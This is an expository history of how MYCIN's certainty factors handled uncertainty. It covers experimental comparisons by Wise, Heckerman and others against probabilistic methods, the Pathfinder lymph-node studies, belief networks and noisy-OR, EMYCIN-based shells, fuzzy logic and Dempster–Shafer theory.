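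Wise found a more damaging case. Suppose a rule requires two conditions. The first had a probability of 0.95 from the start, and no new evidence bears on it, so its certainty factor is 0. The second was improbable but turns out to be true, so its factor is 1. If the conditions are unrelated, the probability that both hold is now 0.95, but the rule does not apply because the minimum of the two factors is 0. The error comes from using a measure of change in belief where the rule depends on the level of belief.

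To measure the combined effect of such errors, Wise built 36 small sets of up to twelve rules and ran each with between 16 and 256 combinations of input probabilities. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the minimum cross-entropy answer, and 0 meant no better than random guessing. MYCIN's average scores for the rule sets ranged from 0.517 to 0.998. At the lowest, its squared error was about half that of random guessing. A probabilistic method that assumed conditional independence never averaged below 0.643. Three of the six methods averaged worse than random guessing on at least one rule set. MYCIN did not, although Wise reports that it was worse than random guessing in particular situations.

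MYCIN scored worst on a rule set in which several rules supported one conclusion and the evidence was conditionally independent, even though this situation should suit its combining formula best. Wise also tested a variant that differed from MYCIN only in letting a rule respond when its evidence was probably false. The variant scored 0.997 on the same rule set, so MYCIN's low score came from ignoring unfavourable evidence.

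The variant was no better than MYCIN overall. Its worst average was 0.011, barely above random guessing, and its four worst rule sets were among MYCIN's best. When a rule's conditions were partly favourable and partly unfavourable, the variant used only the unfavourable one and shifted its estimate too far in that direction. MYCIN left its estimate unchanged, which was often closer to the truth. Two of MYCIN's errors had been cancelling each other, so correcting one let the other affect the results.

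### Tuning the numbers

Wise's experiments calculated each rule's factor from the formal definition, but builders of expert systems seldom did that. They adjusted the numbers until the program gave good answers, so a poor formula might still have worked well with suitable numbers. Researchers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, who had evaluated PROSPECTOR's and MYCIN's methods in separate studies, joined Wise to examine this possibility. In *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems* (online 2013), Wise, Perrin and colleagues generated 109 random problems with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. For each problem, a search procedure found the numbers that brought each method's answers as close as possible to the minimum cross-entropy answers.

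| Method | Numbers to set | Average error in probability | Largest error for one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Simple linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

The errors are root mean squares over 25 combinations of evidence for each problem. After tuning, MYCIN's typical error was about five percentage points, which many applications could tolerate. But a linear equation, which adds a fixed amount for each piece of evidence, was just as accurate and needed fewer numbers. The researchers had included it as a baseline and expected it to come last.

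MYCIN and the linear equation also failed on the same problems. Both were accurate when the effects of the two pieces of evidence came close to adding up:

P(h | both) = P(h | first only) + P(h | second only) − P(h | neither)

The fever example does not meet this condition. The probability of infection is 0.18 with chills only, 0.08 with a raised white cell count only, and 0.01 with neither, so the right side is 0.25. The actual probability with both signs is 0.57. By the equation Wise and colleagues fitted to their results, a gap this large would give even a perfectly tuned MYCIN a typical error of about 0.04.

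The independence model did better because it has a separate number for each of the four combinations of evidence, including the one with both signs present. This advantage requires many more numbers as findings are added, because their combinations multiply. The test was also somewhat unfair to MYCIN, as the researchers noted, because it did not allow rules with two conditions joined by "and", which would have let the method represent an interaction between the signs. The search procedure also tuned the methods to known correct answers, whereas the builders of an expert system had only an expert's opinion of its output.

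### People building whole systems

Some defenders of certainty factors argued that people found them natural to use, and that this would make up for any inaccuracy in the formulas. In the late 1980s, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues tested this with 60 volunteers from McDonnell Douglas, ranging from experienced builders of expert systems to people new to the technology (*Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, online 2013).

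The volunteers first learned to use temperature and pressure readings to judge whether an imaginary machine was working. The probability of a malfunction was 0.9 if both readings were high, 0.2 if only one was, and 0.1 if neither was. Each person practised until about 85% of their answers were correct, which was close to the best possible score. The researchers then randomly assigned ten people to each of six methods. Each person used their assigned method to build, test and adjust a small expert system, which the researchers ran on 30 new cases.

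| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when only one was high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Independence model | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Linear equation | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy set theory | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the readings were mixed, a system that always answered "working" would have been right about 80% of the time. The EMYCIN systems were right 31% of the time, and they usually reported a malfunction that was not there. The volunteers who built them had not made this mistake during practice, when they were no more likely than the other volunteers to guess "malfunction" on mixed readings.

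The arithmetic of certainty factors suggests how this could happen. For two separate rules to give a combined 0.9 when both readings are high, each needs a factor of about 0.68. One high reading then gives 0.68 by itself, unless another rule counts the normal reading as evidence against a malfunction. A single rule requiring both readings to be high would have avoided the problem. At least one person produced a very accurate system with each method, but the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems with explicit rules for mixed readings generally did worse than those without. Vaughan and colleagues concluded that the volunteers had difficulty seeing how their rules interacted.

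PROSPECTOR used probabilities, and its users did slightly worse than EMYCIN's. The difficulty therefore lay in expressing the knowledge as separate rules, whichever kind of number the rules used. The volunteers' ratings of ease and consistency did not differ significantly between methods, so they did not find certainty factors noticeably more natural. However, each person had used only one method and could not compare it with another. The machine was also far simpler than a medical problem, and a few practice sessions are a poor substitute for years of expertise, as the researchers pointed out.

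### Three methods for diagnosing lymph nodes

The most realistic comparison came from Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases from lymph node samples. It covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features. Heckerman and his colleagues first gave it a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, and Bharat Nathwani, the expert who supplied its knowledge, thought it worked fairly well. They then switched to simple Bayes without telling him, and after a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

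Heckerman (1988, online 2013) followed this up with a formal test in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. The test used 26 difficult cases, chosen at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis repeated. A trainee pathologist recorded the features, and three methods calculated the probability of each disease, all using Nathwani's estimates of how common each disease was and how often it produced each feature.

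Two of the methods were closely related to certainty factors. Odds-likelihood updating multiplied the likelihood ratios for each disease separately, as MYCIN's formula does under Heckerman's definition, and then scaled the results to add up to 1. The Dempster–Shafer-type method used MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence, x + y − xy, but its inputs were posterior probabilities. It therefore combined levels of belief as if they were changes in belief, which is the mistake Horvitz and Heckerman suspected in MYCIN.

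Nathwani rated each set of results from 0 to 10 for how well it reflected his own beliefs. Heckerman also measured how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do. Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving each possible diagnosis, and stated what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to escape it. The last column gives the average loss compared with the best diagnosis, in chances of death per million.

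| Method | Nathwani's rating | Best diagnosis chosen (of 24) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Dempster–Shafer type | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

Using the Dempster–Shafer-type method instead of simple Bayes was as bad for the average patient as an extra 1 in 100 risk of death. Heckerman gives two reasons. The method counts the prior probability again with every feature. If a disease has a prior of 0.10 and twenty features have no bearing on it, the posterior given each feature is still 0.10, but the formula combines them into 0.88. The method also ignores evidence against a disease, so a feature that rules the disease out leaves its score unchanged. Heckerman suspected that this second fault was more harmful. MYCIN only partly shared it, because its experts could write rules with negative factors.

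The difference between simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating was much smaller. It appeared only in Nathwani's ratings, at a significance level of 0.07, which Heckerman counted as significant although it misses the usual standard of 0.05. The two methods led to equally good diagnoses. Odds-likelihood updating tends to spread probability too widely among competing diseases. Suppose three equally common diseases produce each of ten features with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. If all ten are present, both methods rank the first disease highest, but simple Bayes gives it a probability of 0.95 and odds-likelihood updating gives it only 0.57.

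Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood results in five of the 24 cases. Heckerman's explanation is that simple Bayes was too confident because some features overlapped in ways the program did not represent, and that the odds-likelihood method partly corrected this overconfidence by tending to spread probability. Errors had also offset each other in Wise's experiments.

The results depend on a single expert, who supplied the program's knowledge and also judged its output. Two of the original 26 cases were excluded because Nathwani found their feature lists confusing. In those same two cases, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating had given every disease a probability of zero. Heckerman warned against applying the findings to other fields. Still, researchers had claimed at each of the first three workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence that the choice of method makes no significant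 difference in large, real systems, and the findings were enough to refute that claim.

Pathfinder's errors were more likely to cause harm than MYCIN's. Pathologists entered many features for each case, and most features affected the score of many diseases, so the program used its combining formula constantly. It also had to name one disease, and a mistake could leave Hodgkin's disease untreated while the chance of a cure fell from 90% to less than 20%.

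## How belief networks represent the same knowledge

Simple Bayes did best on the lymph node cases even though it could not represent overlaps between features. A belief network, or Bayesian network, can represent these overlaps without needing a number for every combination of findings. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe describe it as similar to the certainty factor model but grounded in probability theory. Several researchers developed the idea independently, beginning with Sewall Wright in 1921, and it attracted attention in artificial intelligence in the 1980s.

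### Variables, arrows and tables

Heckerman's network for the burglar alarm story has six variables, each true or false, and five arrows. The arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from earthquake to the newscast, and from the alarm to each neighbour's call. An arrow means the probability of the second variable may depend on the first. The arrows cannot form a loop.

The variables at the tail of the arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values:

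| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | None | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | None | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | Burglary, earthquake | 0.96 with both, 0.95 with burglary only, 0.2 with earthquake only, 0.01 with neither |
| Newscast | Earthquake | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0002 without |
| Watson's call | Alarm | 0.8 with the alarm, 0.4 without |
| Gibbons's call | Alarm | 0.4 with the alarm, 0.04 without |

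The network needs 12 numbers. A complete description of six true-or-false variables needs 63.

The missing arrows account for the difference. No arrow runs from burglary to Watson's call, so once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, a burglary makes the call neither more nor less likely. In general, once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, the variable is independent of all the others except those downstream of it. Each missing arrow is a claim about the world that may be wrong. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that if Holmes suspected his neighbour of being the thief, the network would need an arrow from burglary to the call.

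Six variables form 15 pairs, and arrows join only five of them in this network. If arrows joined all 15, the tables would contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 numbers, which is 63 again.

Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(all six) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake) × P(newscast | earthquake) × P(Watson's call | alarm) × P(Gibbons's call | alarm)

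The 12 numbers therefore determine the probabilities of all 64 possible states. To answer a question, a program adds up the probabilities of the states that fit the evidence and finds the share of that total that comes from states in which the hypothesis is true. Simple Bayes is the special case of a network with one disease variable, an arrow from it to each finding, and no other arrows.

### The alarm case in probabilities

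The calculation is easier to follow with an imaginary ten million evenings:

| | Burglary | No burglary |
|---|---|---|
| All evenings | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Alarm sounds | 950 | 100,560 |
| Both neighbours call | 305 | 190,554 |

Both neighbours call on 190,859 evenings, and a burglary occurs on 305 of them, so the calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.0001 to about 0.0016. The probability stays low because burglaries are rare and the callers are unreliable. The alarm has sounded on only 17% of the evenings when both call.

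The next table adds the earthquake news:

| What Holmes knows | Burglary | Alarm | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Both calls | 0.0016 | 0.17 | 0.0012 |
| Both calls and the news | 0.0006 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| The news only | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

After the calls about the alarm, news of an earthquake makes it much more probable that the alarm sounded and less probable that there was a burglary. Without the calls, the news leaves the probability of a burglary unchanged. The rules could not produce both results, even with an extra rule from earthquake to burglary. The network has no arrow between earthquake and burglary, and nobody had to estimate how one affects the other. The drop in the probability of a burglary follows from the alarm's probability table, because an earthquake is enough to explain the alarm.

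Heckerman's likelihood-ratio formula converts these results back into certainty factors, which can then be compared with those from the original rules:

| What Holmes knows | Likelihood ratio for burglary | Equivalent certainty factor | Factor from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls | 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the news | 5.9 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| The news only | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The results in the first row agree because the factors on the rules match the probabilities in the network. Watson is twice as likely to call if the alarm has sounded, which gives a factor of 0.5. Gibbons is ten times as likely to call, which gives 0.9. The alarm is about 94 times as likely with a burglary as without one, which gives 0.99. MYCIN's chaining formula also works well here because a burglary almost always sets off the alarm. The rules go wrong only when the support for the alarm comes from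 one of its causes.

The factor of 0.94 was thus an accurate measure of how far the calls should change Holmes's belief, not the probability of a burglary, which was about 1 in 630. If burglaries happened on one evening in ten, the same calls would make that probability 0.64, but the factor would still be 0.94 because the rules contain no prior probability.

### The objections of the 1970s

In the foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), Shortliffe lists the main objections to probability in the 1970s: unrealistic independence assumptions, too many estimates, tables that were hard to revise, and slow calculations.

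A belief network lets the expert choose the independence assumptions, whereas MYCIN's functions imposed them. One of those imposed was the false assumption that learning of an earthquake doesn't change the probability of a burglary once Holmes knows about the alarm. Heckerman adds that people can judge whether two things are related much more easily than they can estimate a probability. The expert therefore draws the graph first and supplies the numbers afterwards.

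The number of probabilities the expert must supply depends on how many parents each variable has. A network with 20 yes-or-no variables, each with at most two parents, needs no more than 80, while a complete description needs 1,048,575. But if most of the variables depend directly on one another, the network saves little.

The expert can also choose the direction of each judgement. All of Heckerman's arrows run from cause to effect, but Holmes could reverse the one between earthquake and newscast if he preferred to estimate the probability of an earthquake given the news. The program can calculate in either direction.

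Reversing an arrow sometimes requires adding another. If the arrow ran from alarm to burglary, as MYCIN's rule did, the network would also need an arrow from earthquake to burglary, because the two are related once Holmes knows that the alarm has sounded. The network would then need 13 numbers instead of 12. The rule from alarm to burglary left out the relation between earthquake and burglary.

Heckerman and Horvitz extend the story to show how to revise a network. Holmes realises that it is the first of April and remembers playing a prank on his neighbour the year before. The expert adds a variable for April Fools' Day, with an arrow to the neighbour's call. Only the call's table has to change, because no other variable has a new parent. In a rule base with a rule for every combination of observations, the number of rules would double. The network with two neighbours goes from 12 numbers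 to 15 if the date affects only Watson.

This modularity is weaker than the kind MYCIN's designers wanted. Before changing any table, the expert must consider how the new variable relates to all the others, and the new variable may reveal a dependence between two existing ones. After that review, the expert has to change only the tables of the affected variables.

The network also needs 12 numbers, compared with five for the original rules, and two of the 12 are the prior probabilities that MYCIN's designers had tried to avoid. Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledge the extra estimates and computation but argue that representing the same dependencies with rules usually takes more work.

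### The cost of exact answers

Adding up every possible state is easy with six yes-or-no variables, but 40 have about a trillion states. Faster methods use the missing arrows between variables to reorganise the sum. In a chain of ten such variables leading to an observation, adding up all the combinations takes 1,024 products. A program that works along the chain, calculating each variable's probabilities from those of the variable before it, needs only about 40 multiplications.

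Judea Pearl's algorithm extends this idea to branching networks. Lucas, in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, describes the arrows as communication channels between variables that each make a local calculation. Each variable receives causal information from its parents and diagnostic information from its effects. The algorithm keeps the two separate, then multiplies them to get the variable's probability.

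MYCIN's single number for the alarm mixed these two kinds of support. In Pearl's method, the message from the alarm to burglary depends on the calls and on the probability of an earthquake. If nobody has called, there is no diagnostic information about the alarm, so the message does not change the probability of burglary, whatever the news reports.

The basic algorithm is exact when there is at most one path between any two variables, as in the alarm network. If there are several paths, the same evidence can reach a variable twice. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method that avoids this by grouping variables into overlapping clusters and passing messages between the clusters. The calculation inside a cluster must cover every combination of its variables' values, so large clusters are slow to compute.

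In 1990 Gregory Cooper, who had carried out the rounding experiment on MYCIN with Clancey, proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. An exact method that was fast for every network would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The objection about computation was therefore partly right, but many useful networks have a structure that makes them easy to solve.

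Pathfinder updated the probabilities of all its diseases in less than a second for most features, but it took almost 20 minutes for some features in a large cluster describing lymphoid cells. Its algorithm used the independence between clusters in the network but tried every combination within each cluster, so there was room for improvement.

### Building a large network for Pathfinder

Shortliffe writes in his foreword that most of the early work on belief networks had bothered him because it was theoretical and nobody had built a substantial, effective system. Pathfinder IV was meant to be such a system. It replaced Pathfinder III's simple Bayes model with a belief network that represented dependencies among lymph node features.

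Heckerman and Bharat Nathwani, the expert on the project, first tried to draw the whole network directly and failed. They succeeded by building it from small comparisons. Nathwani linked pairs of diseases that a pathologist might confuse, then drew a small network for each pair, containing only the features that help to tell the two apart. One pair of Hodgkin's disease subtypes had four such features. A program combined the small networks into a large one.

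The resulting network needed 74,854 probabilities, far too many for Nathwani to estimate individually, so he grouped diseases in which a feature was equally likely. The amount of dead tissue, for example, depends mainly on how aggressive a disease is, so he could give one set of probabilities for all diseases of similar aggressiveness. This reduced the number of estimates to 13,736, fewer than Pathfinder III needed.

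| | Pathfinder III (simple Bayes) | Pathfinder IV (belief network) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent on the structure | 8 | 43 |
| Hours spent on the probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

Nathwani thus supplied a probability about every ten seconds. He could rarely repeat an estimate to more than one significant figure. An earlier version misdiagnosed more than 10% of the cases in preliminary tests because he had given a probability of zero to a feature that was merely unlikely in the correct disease, a mistake that a belief network does not prevent.

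Heckerman compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A less specialised pathologist entered the features into both, and Nathwani did not know which version had produced each result. The rating scale and measure of loss were the same as in the earlier test.

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Best diagnosis chosen (of 53) | 47 | 50 |
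| Average loss | 340 | 16 |

Nathwani had said he would pay $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, the better network was worth about $6,000 per case. Heckerman calculated that the 40 extra hours of work would pay for themselves after three cases. This estimate is uncertain because all the losses came from six wrong diagnoses by Pathfinder III and three by Pathfinder IV. The significance level for the difference in losses was 0.08, compared with 0.007 for the ratings.

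As in the earlier test, Nathwani was judging programs built from his own knowledge. The standard for the best diagnosis was his opinion based on the same list of features, not the patient's actual disease. Pathfinder III had one advantage because its builders had refined it on more than 300 imagined cases, compared with about 70 for Pathfinder IV.

Heckerman also examined the 12 cases in which Pathfinder IV's rating was more than 1.5 points higher. In only three did the improvement come directly from dependencies among the observed features. In five others, Nathwani had given better estimates because building the network meant asking him better questions. For example, he could estimate the colour of a cell's cytoplasm separately for each type of large cell, instead of averaging over the types in his head. Grouping the diseases helped in four cases, and in two Nathwani had learned more since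 building the earlier version.

### Certainty factor formulas inside belief networks

A variable with many parents still needs a large table. If ten diseases can each cause a fever, the fever's table has 1,024 entries, one for each combination of diseases. The usual shortcut is a model called noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease has its own chance of causing the fever, independently of the others, and that the patient has no fever only if none of them causes it.

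Suppose that influenza causes a fever with probability 0.8 and a cold does so with probability 0.3. A patient with both has no fever with probability 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, so the probability of a fever is 0.86. This is MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence:

0.8 + 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.86

With noisy-OR, ten diseases that can cause a fever need ten numbers, plus one for a fever that none of them causes. In *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks* (2001), Peter Lucas concluded that noisy-OR and the related noisy-AND appear to be reinventions of MYCIN's combining functions. He argued that researchers had been too quick to regard certainty factors as only of historical interest, because similar structures are common in practical belief networks.

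MYCIN's chaining formula also has an exact meaning in this setting. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides based on Lucas's paper, gives an example in which the patient certainly has a cold and has influenza with probability 0.6. Influenza contributes 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and combining this with 0.3 for the cold gives 0.636, the same answer as the belief network. The multiplication is correct because the example assumes that influenza cannot contribute to a fever when the patient does not have it.

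The similarity extends to the 1975 definition. Suppose that a fever occurs in 5% of people with neither illness and 81% of those with influenza alone. Heckerman's equations for noisy-OR then give the strength of influenza as a cause:

(0.81 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.8

This is Shortliffe and Buchanan's measure of belief, except that the probability without any of the causes replaces the prior probability. The alarm network also contains a noisy-OR. Its alarm probabilities are 0.95 for burglary only, 0.2 for earthquake only and 0.01 for neither. From these, the noisy-OR gives 0.96 for both, which matches Heckerman's table, so Holmes didn't need to specify that value separately.

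Noisy-OR is valid only if the causes act separately. Heckerman's medical example is inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, which either appendicitis or a ruptured ectopic pregnancy can cause. Appendicitis irritates the lining with substances that leak from the appendix, while a ruptured ectopic pregnancy irritates it with blood. Neither process makes the other more or less likely to cause inflammation, so noisy-OR is a good approximation. It would not be valid if one disease suppressed the other's symptoms.

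Lucas's finding does not justify the way MYCIN used the formula. Noisy-OR combines several causes of one effect, whereas MYCIN usually combined several effects of one cause, such as the signs of an infection. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013) compares noisy-OR and a model equivalent to MYCIN's formula as separate methods of diagnosis on 20 difficult cases.

Noisy-OR also fills in only one table, and the rest of the network still supports inference from the effect back to its causes. Suppose that influenza and colds are independent, each affects 10% of patients, and nothing else causes a fever. A fever raises the probability of a cold from 0.10 to 0.33. If a test then shows that the patient has influenza, the probability of a cold falls to 0.11. MYCIN would have needed a separate rule for that combination of findings.

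## How certainty factors spread and why researchers returned to probability

MYCIN's designers had kept its medical rules separate from the program that applied them, so they expected the program to work just as well with rules about another subject. In the autumn of 1974 William van Melle began testing this with the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a chapter of the Stanford group's 1984 book, describes the attempt. Van Melle chose the car's horn circuit because it was simple, and wrote fifteen rules for finding faults in it. Under one rule, the mechanic should replace the horn's relay if the horn is silent, the relay clicks, and a test lamp on one of the relay's terminals stays dark.

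All fifteen rules held with certainty, so the horn program hardly needed MYCIN's method for weighing evidence. But the program showed that the rest of MYCIN could work outside medicine, and the group set out to make a general tool. Joshua Lederberg suggested the name "Essential MYCIN", which became EMYCIN.

### Systems built with EMYCIN

By the end of the decade, developers had used EMYCIN in several areas of medicine and one of engineering (van Melle, 1979, *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs*). One medical system, PUFF, interpreted lung function tests. At Rutgers University, the builders of IRIS, a program for diagnosing glaucoma, also adopted certainty factors.

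Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes two systems that were built with the shell but handled uncertainty differently. SACON advised engineers on how to set up a computer simulation of a structure such as an aircraft wing. It had 170 rules and did not use certainty factors. Its builders estimated the worst stresses with cautious mathematical models, which let the program draw definite conclusions from inexact knowledge. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, had 63 rules and needed certainty factors to weigh signs in the patient's history, none of which was decisive alone.

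EMYCIN let developers choose whether to use certainty factors. In *The Emycin Manual*, van Melle, Scott and colleagues write that rules "may have associated measures of certainty". A count of EMYCIN systems would therefore overstate how many developers relied on certainty factors.

The EMYCIN shell also suited only some problems. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends it for choosing among a fixed list of answers from one snapshot of data. The Stanford group abandoned EMYCIN in two later medical programs, VM and ONCOCIN, which needed tighter control over the order of their steps.

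### Commercial shells

Companies soon sold their own versions of EMYCIN. Teknowledge had based S.1 and M.1 on it, and Texas Instruments had based its Personal Consultant on it, according to a progress report of about 1985 from SUMEX-AIM, Stanford's computing centre for artificial intelligence in medicine. The centre had also given research laboratories more than 200 copies of seven programs, including EMYCIN. Van der Gaag noted in 1989 that many other shells used EMYCIN's version of the certainty factor model.

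According to wall text from a 1985–86 exhibition, preserved by the Computer History Museum, several hundred expert systems were in industrial use. That figure includes systems that did not use certainty factors. One of the systems, built with help from Texas Instruments, diagnosed faults in the cookers that the Campbell Soup Company used to sterilise canned food.

Most of these systems were probably small. *AI memories*, a blogger's recollections of the software business on Software Memories, reports that a good shell could handle hundreds of rules and that only a few systems had thousands. With few rules bearing on each question, a developer could often find a bad interaction by running test cases and correct it by hand. Certainty factors could therefore give acceptable results in many small systems, though they would have failed in a program like Pathfinder, where most findings affected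 many diseases.

### Practical reasons for using them

A developer who acquired a shell usually acquired its method of handling uncertainty too. Using probability instead would have meant replacing part of the program, and many buyers had no special knowledge of the subject. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote a guide to microcomputer shells for managers and planners as well as developers.

Certainty factors also required little computation. Each step needs only a few arithmetical operations on numbers the program already has, and Van der Gaag attributes part of the method's success to this simplicity. On the computers for which Stanford wrote EMYCIN, the shell and its programming language left only about 80,000 words of memory for the rules and the working data of a consultation. A single certainty factor for each hypothesis took up very little of this memory.

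The speed of collecting the numbers is harder to assess. CLOT's builders obtained its first 60 rules from a third-year medical student in three days, spending about one person-hour per rule. SACON's rules took about four hours each, although nobody had to choose certainty factors for them. The two projects differed in other ways, and CLOT's builders had better editing tools, but the figures suggest that most of the time went into working out the content of the rules. A second number for each rule might have added little time, judging by how quickly Bharat Nathwani later supplied Pathfinder's probabilities.

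MYCIN's designers would have needed separate numbers for the strength of the evidence and for the costs and benefits of treatment, but *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that their infectious disease specialists were unwilling or unable to be so precise. The designers had also looked for a method without numbers, in which a few pieces of "weakly suggestive" evidence would add up to "moderately suggestive" evidence. They rejected it because they could not say how many pieces it should take, and because any fixed number would make the conclusions jump from one category to the next.

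MYCIN's reputation also helped certainty factors spread. In the *Foreword* to the Stanford book, Newell called the program "the granddaddy of expert systems" and said the laboratory behind it had influenced the early field more than any other. A developer could reasonably copy a program that had matched specialists in a blinded test, even though the test showed little about the quality of its certainty factors.

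None of these reasons depends on the 1975 arguments against probability, and by 1984 the designers no longer defended the theory they had built on those arguments. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that their attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory "was flawed". It describes the model as a set of rules of thumb and suggests reading a certainty factor as the increased importance of acting on a conclusion. Certainty factors spread most widely at about this time, when commercial shells based on EMYCIN were reaching the market.

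### Fuzzy logic

Developers who distrusted Bayes' theorem had alternatives to certainty factors. One was fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed from the 1960s onward and which deals with vague words. A physician may know exactly what dose a patient received and still hesitate to call it "adequate". Fuzzy logic gives the statement "the dose was adequate" a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In its usual form, a statement joined by "and" takes the lowest degree of truth among its parts, and one joined by "or" takes the highest. MYCIN used the same minimum and maximum to combine the conditions of its rules.

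MYCIN asked physicians whether an earlier dose had been adequate, and accepted answers such as "yes (0.7)". A program using fuzzy logic would have compared two curves, one for what the user meant by "adequate" and one for what the rule's author meant. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* calls this "an unnecessary layer of detail", given how imprecise the information was. But an answer of 0.7 in MYCIN could mean either that the dose was somewhat low or that the physician was fairly sure it had been correct.

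### Dempster–Shafer theory

The MYCIN group was more interested in a theory that the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book. Jean Gordon, a mathematician who had come to Stanford as a medical student, worked out with Shortliffe how MYCIN might use it. They wrote in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that they were attracted by how the theory handles evidence that narrows the possibilities without favouring any one of them. For instance, a Gram stain may show that an organism is gram-negative but give no reason to prefer one gram-negative species to another.

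Their example is a patient with jaundice from one of four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. One finding supports a disease of the liver itself (hepatitis or cirrhosis) to degree 0.6. In ordinary probability the remaining 0.4 would go to gallstones and cancer, but Dempster–Shafer theory leaves it uncommitted among all four diseases. A second finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, which the theory treats as support for the other three as a group. The remaining 0.3 is again uncommitted.

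To combine the findings, the program multiplies each amount from the first by each amount from the second. It assigns the product to the diseases that are compatible with both:

| | Not hepatitis (0.7) | Uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis (0.6) | Cirrhosis: 0.42 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
| Uncommitted (0.4) | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer: 0.28 | Any of the four: 0.12 |

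The belief in a group of diseases is the sum of the values assigned to that group and to every smaller group inside it. Belief in a liver disease is therefore 0.42 + 0.18, or 0.60. The theory also defines plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that the hypothesis is false. For hepatitis, belief is 0, because no evidence supports it specifically, and plausibility is 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much the evidence leaves undecided.

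Sometimes two findings contradict each other. If a third finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8, some of the products fit no disease because they would require the patient both to have hepatitis and not to have it. These products add up to 0.56. Dempster's rule discards them and divides the others by the remaining 0.44, which gives hepatitis a belief of 0.545.

This theory can represent the judgment of the expert who had called the evidence for streptococcus 0.7 but would not accept 0.3 against it, because it leaves the 0.3 uncommitted. It also contains part of the certainty factor model. If two rules support the same hypothesis with strengths of 0.4 and 0.7, both methods combine them to give 0.82. Gordon and Shortliffe traced the formula for this combination back to Jakob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713.

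MYCIN's certainty factors and Dempster's rule differ when the evidence conflicts. If one rule supports a hypothesis to degree 0.8 and another opposes it equally, MYCIN's factor is 0, the same as with no evidence. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.44 to the hypothesis and 0.44 to its negation, so a user can see strong evidence on both sides.

They also treat competing hypotheses differently. Gordon and Shortliffe worked through eight rules about an infection that must come from one of three organisms. The table's EMYCIN column shows the results of applying EMYCIN's revised formula to the same rules.

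| Organism | Rules in favour | Rules against | EMYCIN's factor | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 0.4, 0.3 | None | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| *Pseudomonas* | 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | −0.77 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Under Dempster's rule, the evidence against the other two organisms raises belief in *Streptococcus* from 0.58 to 0.70. EMYCIN calculated each certainty factor separately and did not make this adjustment.

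Gordon and Shortliffe never put the theory into MYCIN. With 120 organisms there are 2¹²⁰ possible groups, or more than a trillion trillion trillion. Barnett's shortcut avoids listing them if every rule is about a single organism. The theory's main attraction was the ability to reason about families of organisms, but rules about families would have made the calculation grow exponentially again. Physicians often choose treatment by family, and Gordon and Shortliffe admitted that MYCIN had divided evidence about families among individual species with factors "based more on guesswork than on solid data".

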